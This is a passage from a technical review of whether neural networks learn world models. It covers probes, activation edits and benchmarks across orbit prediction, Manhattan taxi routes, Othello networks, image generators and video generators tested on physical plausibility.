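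$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r(t)}{\lVert\mathbf r(t)\rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. With many past positions, a network can instead calculate the ellipse and continue along it. To see which method the networks used, the researchers trained linear probes to read the force and the properties of the ellipse from the networks' internal activations.

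| Past positions | Force, variation explained | Ellipse, variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

This supports the objection that a good predictor of orbits does not have to represent force. The network with 100 positions also made more accurate long forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This result is a problem for the argument from compactness, which assumes that better prediction requires learning more of the mechanism.

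The two methods make different predictions when something disturbs the planet. Suppose a collision speeds up a planet on a circular orbit by 10 percent. Its new orbit is an ellipse that takes 42 percent longer to complete. A network that uses the law of force needs only the first two positions after the collision to continue correctly, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mostly be fitting the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will generalize much further.

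Their result also doesn't show that the network learned the whole law of gravity. The strength of the star's pull, $GM$, was 1 in every training orbit, so the network couldn't learn how force depends on mass. It may have absorbed the star's mass into a constant, as the power curve did with gravity. The researchers read the force with probes, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the network would use it in a new task.

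### Force from a few labels

Another objection is that fine-tuning may not use what a network already contains. With only a few examples, fine-tuning adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error fastest, which may bypass an accurate representation of force. The control in the original experiment cannot rule this out, because it received the true state directly and didn't have to find it inside a network.

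One way around the problem is to compare networks that differ in their original training but receive identical fine-tuning. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) did this with transformers trained on 100,000 two-body orbits. Each network was fine-tuned on 25 force labels per orbit, for eight planets at two sampling intervals, and tested on 424 other points. The main score was the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when their directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular.

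The plain transformer scored 0.337, and the best of nine versions scored 0.544. That version predicted how far the planet moved relative to the star, and during its original training it also learned to predict how its own internal description of each body would change. Neither task required force labels. The improvement is roughly equivalent to reducing a constant angular error from 70° to 57°.

The researchers also tested the fine-tuned networks on altered orbits without further training:

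| Test | Plain transformer | Best version | Best version ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original orbits | 0.337 | 0.544 | 13 of 16 cases |
| More elongated orbits (eccentricity 0.45) | 0.308 | 0.508 | 12 of 16 cases |
| Star with twice the mass | 0.271 | 0.413 | 12 of 16 cases |

So changes to the original training can make a law easier to learn afterwards, but the recovery is only partial. The best network was still far off on the direction of the force, even though that direction depends only on where the two bodies are. The comparison also rests on one training run per version, and Christou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested how force grows with mass.

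Here too, the version that forecast the original orbits most accurately was not the best at predicting force. It calculates each body's movement from its distance and motion relative to the others, and its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.063 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), compared with 0.140 for the version that predicted force best.

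### Taxi routes through Manhattan

An earlier test by some of the same researchers needs no fine-tuning. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, considered systems with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. They used the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the theory of formal languages, by which two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to equivalent states exactly when they allow the same continuations:

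$$s_1x\ \text{is valid}\iff s_2x\ \text{is valid, for every continuation }x.$$

The continuations have to be long enough to expose what the model hasn't learned. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability will propose a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Only a continuation long enough to fill a column will show that the program doesn't count the discs.

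The researchers derived two measures from this. Sequence compression checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction checks whether it finds the continuations that separate two different states. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent.

They applied these measures to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consists of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". The starting points and destinations came from real taxi records, but the researchers generated the routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. The three sets of routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks.

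| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, the first model found the shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of places. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. Replacing just 1 percent of turns at random reduced the share of its rides that were valid from 99 to 69 percent. The random-walk model did much better, but when the researchers replaced 75 percent of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 51 percent of its rides were valid.

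They also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of the random-walk model's rides. Whenever a ride used a street that doesn't exist, the reconstruction program added one, choosing the street that allowed the most of the ride's later turns. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct rides at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

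Results for transformers trained on Othello games also depended on the training data. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. With 10 percent random detours, the first completed 5 percent of games validly and the second 97 percent. Good players avoid most legal positions, so training on their games does little to make a network keep track of the whole board.

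The compression test and the later probe measure different things, which may explain why the transformer scored near-perfectly on the first and poorly on the second, even though the probe's 20 million games were presumably also synthetic. A network can continue correctly from two histories that lead to the same board and still treat those histories differently when it learns a new label from 100 examples.

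### A correct map and a lost taxi

The compression test samples 30 continuations after one history and fails the model if even one step is unacceptable after the other history. If the continuations average 30 steps and errors are independent, a model can fail half the time while erring on fewer than one step in a thousand. A low score can come from rare errors later in the ride, even if the model represented both histories as ending at the same place.

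*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that this is largely what happened in the random-walk model. The researchers could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. In all 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, including the 94 that failed it, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations for both histories. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the histories, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, so the score depended mainly on how difficult the rest of the ride was.

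The model also uses its internal map. Beckmann and colleagues replaced the internal code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection, where a different turn would reach the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model switched to the correct turn for the new intersection in more than half of cases.

Its errors come from losing track of the taxi. The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a space with far fewer dimensions. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it, and the model then proposes a turn that is legal only there. This happens mostly on rides unlike those in training. The rides behind the reconstructed map typically started 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct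 position throughout each ride, performance improved on every test:

| Test of the random-walk model | Original | With stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This is strong evidence against the claim that the random-walk model lacks a coherent map. But the remaining failures matter to anyone relying on its directions. The modest gains on detours and compression suggest that a weak position signal is not the only cause of these failures.

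The defence doesn't extend to the other two taxi models. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 percent of intersections from the model trained on shortest paths and 17 percent from the one trained with simulated traffic. Both models did represent the direction of the destination, which helps explain how they could plan routes without much of a map. All three models almost always chose legal turns, so the share of legal turns could not be used to detect this difference between them.

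The random-walk model also groups intersections by their legal turns, much as the Othello networks seemed to group boards. For 91 percent of intersections, the internal code is closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to any other group's average. This grouping makes errors less harmful, because when the model mistakes one intersection for another, a turn that is legal at the wrong one is often legal at the right one too. But individual intersections can still be told apart, so evidence of similar grouping in Othello doesn't show that a network has failed to represent the full board.

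Other researchers have tried to improve the taxi models by changing how they are trained. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and more robust routes when a model predicts several turns at once, although its detour test replaced only 1 percent of turns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and found that adding layers helped substantially but widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on random walks. It raised the share of street connections they could read from the network from 81.9 to 94.8 percent, but raised success on detours only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent.

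## Evidence from inside the network

The two skull networks were organised differently inside but produced the same picture, so no test of their outputs could have told them apart. To find out whether a network implements a mechanism internally, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next.

### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a video generator represents the speed of a ball. We run it on many clips in which we know the speed $v$, and for each clip we record the activations $h$ of one layer. On some of the clips we then fit a probe, which in the simplest case is linear:

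$$\hat v=w\cdot h+b.$$

Fitting sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the values that bring $\hat v$ closest to the true speed. If the probe is also accurate on the remaining clips, the speed can be decoded from that layer. To read a category, such as whether a square on a game board is empty, the probe computes one such sum for each category and outputs the category with the largest sum.

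A quantity that a probe can decode from the network may have no effect on the output. When a prompt specifies a gravity of 1.62 m/s², a probe could presumably decode that number from the part of the generator that processes the prompt, since the text contains it. But in the gravity experiments, the requested value had almost no effect on how objects fell.

The probe may also compute the quantity it is meant to detect. The copier in the falling-ball example contains only clips sorted by height, with no law. A probe that can take square roots would still calculate the correct fall time from the requested height, even for a 20 m drop. Even a linear probe would succeed between 1 and 5 m, because a straight line stays within one frame of the true fall time over that range.

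One safeguard is to keep the probe simple and to check that an equally simple probe fails on the network's input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build both conditions into a definition. Let $s$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(s)$ the input that it produces, and $f_1$ the network's computation up to a chosen layer. That layer contains a world model if a simple function $g$ recovers a chosen description $\varphi(s)$ of the world,

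$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(s))\big)=\varphi(s),$$

and if no equally simple function recovers it from $\alpha(s)$ directly. The second condition excludes more than one might expect. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can read the coordinates of cities from the activations of the language model Llama-2. But counts of which words appear near one another already contain a rough linear map of geography, so the language model may not have had to work one out.

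Another safeguard is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. Random weights still pass on much of the information in the input, so only the difference between the probe's scores on the two copies shows what training added. In a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, the tester gives each kind of input a random label and fits the same type of probe to those labels. If a probe scores 97 percent on the real labels and 95 percent on the random ones, it can memorize labels, so its high score on the real ones is little evidence of what the network represents.

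None of these checks shows that the network uses the quantity. To test this, the tester edits the activations until the probe gives a different value, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the output changes as expected for the new value.

### The board inside the Othello network

In Othello, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, but the network receives only the names of the squares that the players chose.

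Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To test whether it had memorized games, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

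They then fitted probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7 percent means about one wrong square per board, and 9.4 percent means about six. The board is harder to read from the network trained on championship games, which is consistent with the sequence compression score of 0.00 for a network trained on such games in the transfer experiments.

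Only the two-layer probe gave good results, and such a probe can do some of the computation itself. The same probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, which makes this less of a concern. But the probe could still have finished a computation the network left incomplete, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was roughly what had happened.

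The network mainly represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when $mp=1$ and white when $mp=-1$. To read the colour from $m$ and $p$, a linear probe needs numbers $a$, $b$ and $k$ for which $am+bp+k$ is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Adding the conditions for the two black cases, $m=p=1$ and $m=p=-1$, gives $k>0$, while adding those for the two white cases, where $m$ and $p$ have opposite signs, gives $k<0$. These contradict each other, so no linear probe can read the colour from $m$ and $p$, however clearly the network represents them. A probe with a second layer can, because it can compute the product $mp$.

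When Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 75.0 percent when the squares were labelled by colour. Guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gets 61.8 percent. They also report about 35 percent for an untrained network, but this looks too low, since always answering "empty" would do better.

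A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent a quantity, because the tester may have probed for the wrong one. For instance, a video network might represent a ball's speed relative to the camera, and a probe for its speed relative to the ground could do badly.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, chose one disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to the opposite colour. They had to repeat the edit in every later layer, because the network partly restored the original disc from information they had not edited. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's top $N$ predictions, counting both illegal predictions and missing legal moves.

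The edit reduced the average number of such errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06. Instead of the adjustment procedure, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" removed a disc from the network's board and left 0.02 errors.

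This is strong evidence that the network uses the board. The researchers fitted the probes to boards alone, so the edit contains no information about which moves should become legal, and the rest of the network must compute this. The results on unreachable boards also rule out a memorized list of positions. The network also represents which discs the last move flipped. When the researchers removed that signal for one disc, the predictions fit a board on which the disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit. This fit was less precise than the fit after the board edits.

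The network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves, however. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can, and this becomes more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler methods for late positions, when most empty squares are legal. Editing the board representation still works in those positions, with 0.11 errors, so the network appears to use both the board and the simpler methods.

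### Many local rules

The edits show that the network represents the board internally and uses that representation, but not how it computes the representation or derives moves from it. The network seems to use many rules that each apply to a few particular squares, whereas a programmer would write Othello's rule once and apply it to every square.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that earlier researchers found near the start of the network. It responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 contain discs, and it pushes the network's representation of the board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It responds regardless of who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

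Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicted its neuron's activity from the answers to at most four questions about the board. In one of the layers that turn the board into legal moves, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they used the neurons' average values instead.

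They also tested individual rules. A move to H3, for example, can be legal because of a diagonal or a row. If the trees are right, switching off the neurons for the diagonal should suppress the move when the diagonal makes it legal, but not when the row does. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board.

| Effect on the move | Legal through the targeted line | Legal through another line |
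|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

On average, the move's probability drops only twice as much for the targeted line. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger, which is true only of large losses. In about two thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising these moves, as the researchers acknowledge.

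Whether local rules count as the mechanism depends on the step. Across the 60 playable squares, 960 patterns can make a move legal, counting every direction and length of line. A network that detects each pattern separately makes the same decisions as the programmer's short rule, and because it has no loops, it has to run these checks in parallel anyway. A list of local rules can therefore be a complete implementation of this step on an 8 × 8 board. The programmer's rule would also work unchanged on a 10 × 10 board, but the network would have no neurons for the new squares.

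Keeping track of the board is harder. A program would update it after each move, up to 60 times in a row. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer with eight layers can't do that, so it has to work out the current board in a few parallel steps. The neuron for A4 suggests that it uses rules that are usually right and partly make up for one another's errors. Such rules would approximate the mechanism, and they should fail most often in positions that combine many exceptions to them.

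### Othello networks in 2026

Most recent work no longer tests whether the network represents the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the distinction between squares and colours and looks for structure that separate probes would miss.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of Othello and variants with different rules. In one variant, only the outermost two enclosed discs flip, and in another, enclosed discs disappear. Vectors from a probe for ordinary Othello edited the networks' internal board representation in the variants almost as well as vectors fitted to those games, so the networks didn't build a separate representation for each game.

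In another variant, the rules were the same but every square had a different name. The board vectors for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised it to 0.98. Part of that increase comes from fitting the rotation, since even random vectors reach 0.68 after the best rotation. In a more convincing test, Chawla and colleagues gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through. The network then predicted the correct moves under the scrambled names, so the board representation doesn't depend on what the squares are called.

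In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the game's rules inside the network. They found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, which is unsurprising because training rewards this distinction. Probes can also separate three kinds of illegal move: moves to occupied squares, moves that enclose nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Training treats all three alike, as moves that don't occur.

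Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, from how far the activations shift between one turn and the next. This method scores an illegal move above a legal one about 68 percent of the time, or 75 percent with the best sparse autoencoder. They leave for future work whether editing these signals changes the moves. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58, although its first choice is illegal in only 0.01 percent of cases. The probability on illegal moves could come from mistakes in tracking the board or from the simpler methods for late positions.

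### Depth in an image generator

An image generator might represent the scene it depicts or only the arrangement of colours. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) examined this in Stable Diffusion, which was trained only on two-dimensional images. Linear probes on the model's activations could separate the main object from the background and estimate the relative depth of each part of the scene, even early in denoising, when the picture was still mostly noise.

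The researchers then edited the representation of the foreground, and the object moved in the finished picture. Like the edits to the Othello board, this is evidence that the representation affects the model's output. The evidence is less exact than in Othello, where the rules determine which moves are legal on an edited board. A generated scene has no true depth, so another program has to estimate the depth labels, and there is no single correct picture of the moved object.

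A stricter test would check whether the rest of the scene changes consistently with an edit. If an edit moves a lamp away from the viewer, the lamp should look smaller, objects now in front of it should hide part of it, and the light on the floor should move with it. Even a perfect result would cover only the geometry of a still scene, and a video generator needs more than that to predict motion.

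### Running a video generator backwards

One way to test whether a video generator has learned physics is to probe its activations on clips known to be physically possible or impossible. But a diffusion model normally starts from noise and generates its own clip, so it has no intermediate activations for an existing one. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* solves this problem by running the generator backwards, from the clip to noise.

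In the generators it studies, generation follows a path from pure noise at $t=0$ to a clean, compressed clip at $t=1$. At each point $Z_t$ on the path, the network computes a velocity $v(Z_t,t)$, and the program takes a small step in that direction. The researchers compressed a real clip and stepped the other way,

$$Z_{t-\Delta t}=Z_t-\Delta t\,v(Z_t,t),$$

100 times, until they reached noise. Generating forwards from this noise reproduced the original clip with only minor artefacts.

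The researchers recorded the output of every block, a group of layers that repeats 30 times in two of the three generators and 28 times in the third. They averaged each block's activations over the whole clip and fitted a linear probe to distinguish possible clips from impossible ones. The clips came from two collections, IntPhys and InfLevel. In the impossible ones, an object may vanish behind a screen, change shape while out of sight, pass through something solid, or float without support.

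Halfway along the path, probes for WAN-1.3B, a small generator from the Wan family, classified 81.27 percent of held-out clips correctly, averaged over blocks and types of clip. The figure for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L was 71.36 percent. V-JEPA 2 doesn't generate videos but is trained to predict their content in an internal code instead of in pixels, the approach that LeCun favours. The other two generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also did better on average than all four comparison networks. These results count against the idea that a network has to avoid generating pictures to represent physical plausibility.

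The best single block of WAN-1.3B reached 88.90 percent, but the researchers chose it using the same held-out clips, which slightly inflates the score. In all three generators, the most readable blocks were in the middle or later part of the network.

Probes on the compressed clips scored 50 percent, which is chance. The compressed clips must still carry some physical signal, since the network receives the clip in no other form, so the paper's conclusion that they carry none can't be literally true. The result shows that a linear probe can find the signal only after the network has processed the clip, which satisfies the second condition in the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. However, the paper reports no results for untrained copies of the generators, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from training.

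### Matched clips and familiar clips

The collections pair a possible and an impossible version of each scene, so it matters how the clips are divided into training and test sets. In WAN-1.3B, each probe takes 1,536 numbers as input. If IntPhys contributed as many impossible clips as the 180 possible ones in the intervention tests, a probe would train on only about 216 clips. That is few enough for it to fit almost any labels, so the evidence would depend on its accuracy on the held-out clips.

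The researchers split the data at random, 60 percent for training and 40 percent for testing, and don't say whether matched clips stay together. If they split clip by clip, 60 percent of the test clips have a partner in the training set. This would probably do little harm to the main result. Partners look almost the same but have opposite labels, so a probe that recognised the scene and repeated its label would be wrong. The chance score for the compressed clips also gives no sign of a leak.

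The paper's second measure is more vulnerable to leakage from the training data. The probe scores both versions of a scene for implausibility, and its answer counts as correct if the impossible version scores higher. A probe trained on one of the two versions, with its label, has an unfair advantage. With a clip-by-clip split, this would affect three quarters of all pairs that contain a held-out clip.

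A probe could separate possible clips from impossible ones perfectly even if the network doesn't apply a physical law. Objects in ordinary footage rarely vanish or change shape, so the network could react to clips where they do simply because they are unlike its training data. The paper doesn't report either of two checks that could help separate these explanations. One is to test the probe on events that are unfamiliar but possible, such as a hammer falling slowly on the Moon. If the probe classified these as impossible, it would be measuring familiarity. The other is to fit the probe to one type of violation, such as vanishing objects, and test it on another, such as missing support.

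The result is also weaker on harder clips. On IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the networks scored only about 55 to 68 percent, and the generators did no better overall than the comparison networks.

The paper also has some evidence about quantities. On clips of thrown balls from Kang's simulator, linear regressions on the activations explained at least 99 percent of the variation in starting position. For starting velocity, they explained 88 percent in WAN-1.3B and at least 99 percent in the other two generators. But the position is visible in the first frame, and the velocity is approximately the difference between two positions divided by the time between them. The paper doesn't report how well the same regressions would do on the compressed clips. Gravity was the same in every clip, so the test can't show whether the generators represent it.

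Finally, the signal depends on how precisely the researchers run the generator backwards. With 20 steps instead of 100, WAN-1.3B still reproduces the clip well, but the probes' accuracy falls from 82 to 57 percent. A more accurate method of taking the 20 steps recovers part of the loss. The researchers conclude that the physical information lies along the exact path from noise to clip. But they also cite a concurrent study that found similar signals in CogVideoX-2B after adding random noise to clips, without following any path.

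### Interventions scored by the same probes

To find out which blocks affect the physics of the output, the researchers disturbed one block at a time while the generator produced a clip. They replaced its activations $h$ with

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\,\sigma(h)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma(h)$ the typical spread of the activations and $\alpha=0.5$. They then ran the finished clip backwards through the undisturbed generator and used the existing probes to measure how much less plausible it had become.

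In WAN-1.3B, adding noise to the first nine blocks had the largest effect, although plausibility is easiest to read from block 22. The researchers infer that the network establishes physical structure early and that this structure becomes easy to read only later. That is possible, but noise added early passes through all the remaining blocks, so it may do more damage of every kind.

The scoring can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers fitted the probes to clean clips, both possible and impossible, and then applied them to clips that the noise may have blurred or distorted. A probe can respond to such damage even if every object still moves correctly. Human ratings or a comparison with a measure of general picture quality could have tested for this, but the paper reports neither. The researchers acknowledge that the score may inherit the probe's biases and that the interventions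 provide only partial causal evidence.

Adding noise to a block can show that the block matters, but not that it matters because of the quantity the probe measures. The Othello edits instead pushed the activations towards a particular board, and the rules of the game determined whether the output was correct. The equivalent for video would be to push the activations towards "implausible" and check without the probe whether objects begin to vanish or float.

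### Why a readable signal may not reach the output

Video generators like these still produce impossible clips, perhaps partly because judging a clip is easier than making one. A generator run backwards from a real clip has the whole event as input, so a vanishing object appears as a mismatch between earlier and later frames. To make a clip, the generator starts from noise and has to determine where everything goes before most of the picture exists. The probe results are also compatible with the generators' failure to follow requested values of gravity, because a network could represent whether objects persist without having any variable for the strength of gravity.

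The signal may also be present during generation without affecting the result. To find out, a tester could fit the probe to real clips and apply it while the generator is producing a clip that human raters later judge impossible. If the probe detects the problem, the generator has information it doesn't use, and developers might be able to correct the clip before it is finished. If the probe detects nothing, the generator lacks that information during generation. The paper suggests using these signals to guide generation but doesn't report this test.

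### What a full demonstration would need

For the falling ball, a tester would first have to find variables in the network such as the ball's height, its speed and the strength of gravity, and then trace how the network computes each position from them. Finally, she would have to edit one variable and get the physically correct result. If she changed gravity from 9.81 to 1.62 m/s² inside the network, a ball dropped from 5 m should land after about 60 frames instead of 24, and nothing else in the scene should change.

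The Othello network comes close. Its variables are the 64 squares, and editing them produces almost exactly the right moves. Its computation is only partly known, since short rules describe fewer than half the neurons in the layer where Singh and colleagues counted them. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) goes further in explaining the computation, for a transformer trained on Sudoku. It describes parts of the network that check the puzzle's constraints, and a small circuit that it presents as a complete account of only one type of move, the most common forced placement.

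*MetaOthello* comes closest to editing the law itself. Early in a game, the same moves can be legal under two sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues found a signal in the network's middle layers that indicates which set is in force. Changing this signal changed which rules the network applied, while a matched control edit did not. This resembles changing $g$, except that the network can only switch between two sets of rules it learned in training. Setting gravity to a new value would require a continuous variable.

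The video studies described here only read variables. One reason is that most video generators have no designated place for the state of the scene. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* explains that they treat the entire history of frames as the state instead of keeping a compact one. The ball's speed may therefore be spread over many frames and blocks, and an edit in one place may leave the old value intact elsewhere, as happened in the Othello network.

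The video models adapted to the swinging lamp would be good candidates for this test, because the correct equation is known and the models already follow much of it. A tester could look for the lamp's speed in the activations and raise it by 10 percent as the lamp passes its lowest point. For small swings, the lamp should then swing 10 percent wider but take the same time per swing.

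## Benchmark results for released video generators and interactive world models

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had trained or adapted themselves, or tested generators on a few simulated scenes. A benchmark applies the same cases and scoring rule to many finished systems, including commercial products such as Veo, Kling and Sora. The cases can range from dominoes to melting ice, so the results show how often these products get the physics right and where they fail.

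Testers of released models don't control the training data, and developers rarely disclose it, so a tester can't know that any case is new to a model. Even if she films every scene herself, the model may have trained on similar ones, because videos of common events such as falling dominoes are all over the internet. She also can't tell from a correct clip whether the prediction came from a physical law the model learned, from a similar training clip or, in a commercial product, from a language model that expanded the prompt.

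### Comparison with real recordings

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark first released in 2025 and built from 66 experiments with real objects. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of falling dominoes interrupts the chain. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 videos of 8 seconds each. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), 38 of the experiments concern solid mechanics, 15 fluids, 8 optics, 3 heat and 2 magnetism. A model receives the first 3 seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a description that doesn't give away the outcome. It must then generate the remaining 5 seconds.

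To score the result, a program marks the pixels that change noticeably from frame to frame. It compares the marked region $R$ in the real video with the region $G$ in the generated one:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R\cup G|}.$$

One version of this measure checks only where motion occurs, another also checks when, and a third accounts for how much motion occurs at each place. The final score combines these with the average squared difference between pixels. Two recordings of the same experiment never match perfectly, so the researchers scaled the score to give such a pair 100 percent.

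The best of eight versions of six generators, including Sora, Runway Gen 3 and Pika 1.0, scored 29.5 percent. The models clearly failed to predict what happened, but the score doesn't measure whether they follow any particular physical law. For example, a model loses points if its ball falls at the correct rate but slightly to the left of the real one. Some models also had less information because they received only a single frame.

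*Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) keeps the original recordings but improves the prompts, removes visual artefacts that had been counted as motion, and changes how the results are combined. It also warns that developers now optimise for the benchmark, which had its own challenge at a 2025 conference. *GEOPHYS* uses Physics-IQ to test a program that picks the best of several generated clips. Such a program can raise the score without the generator learning anything new.

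### Does realism go with correct physics?

Motamed and colleagues concluded that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism" in the models they tested. But with only eight model versions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

*Principia* reports a similar separation between visual quality and physical accuracy for six newer generators. All six score about 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark of visual quality, but their physics scores range from 0.15 to 0.42. VBench scores therefore can't be used to identify which current models are better at physics. Because the visual scores barely differ, these results don't show that the two qualities are independent in general.

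Over a wider range of models, video quality and reasoning seem to improve together. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 generators an image and an instruction in each of 436 cases, which cover physics, everyday knowledge, human behaviour, logic and the preservation of information. One score comes from questions about what happens in the clip, and another rates the clip's quality. The five closed commercial systems scored 32.4 to 39.8 out of 100 on the questions and 50.3 to 59.4 for quality, while the six open models scored 14.4 to 17.9 and 21.3 to 30.5. The quality score partly measures reasoning, which exaggerates the agreement, but a developer who improves a model may well improve both. A realistic clip is still poor evidence of correct physics, particularly when comparing models whose clips all look good.

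### Two objects in one scene

An outside tester usually doesn't know the scale or true frame rate of a generated scene, so can't tell whether a ball falls at 9.81 m/s². *Principia* avoids this by comparing two objects in the same clip. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical slopes should reach the bottom at the same time, and a pendulum twice as long as another should take $\sqrt2$ times as long per swing. The benchmark has 529 scenes, based on 401 real recordings, and covers eight phenomena. Each generator receives a first frame and a prompt.

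For six of the phenomena, the law makes two measurable quantities $F_1$ and $F_2$ equal, and the score is

$$S=1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}.$$

A score of 0.95 means the two differ by about 10 percent, and a score of 0.5 means one is three times the other. For projectiles and collisions, the score is the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

| Generator | Blocks of different mass | Solid and hollow cylinder | Pendulums | Springs | Average of all eight |
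|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.519 | 0.099 | 0.419 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.554 | 0.308 | 0.409 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.387 | 0.669 | 0.343 | 0.381 | 0.379 |
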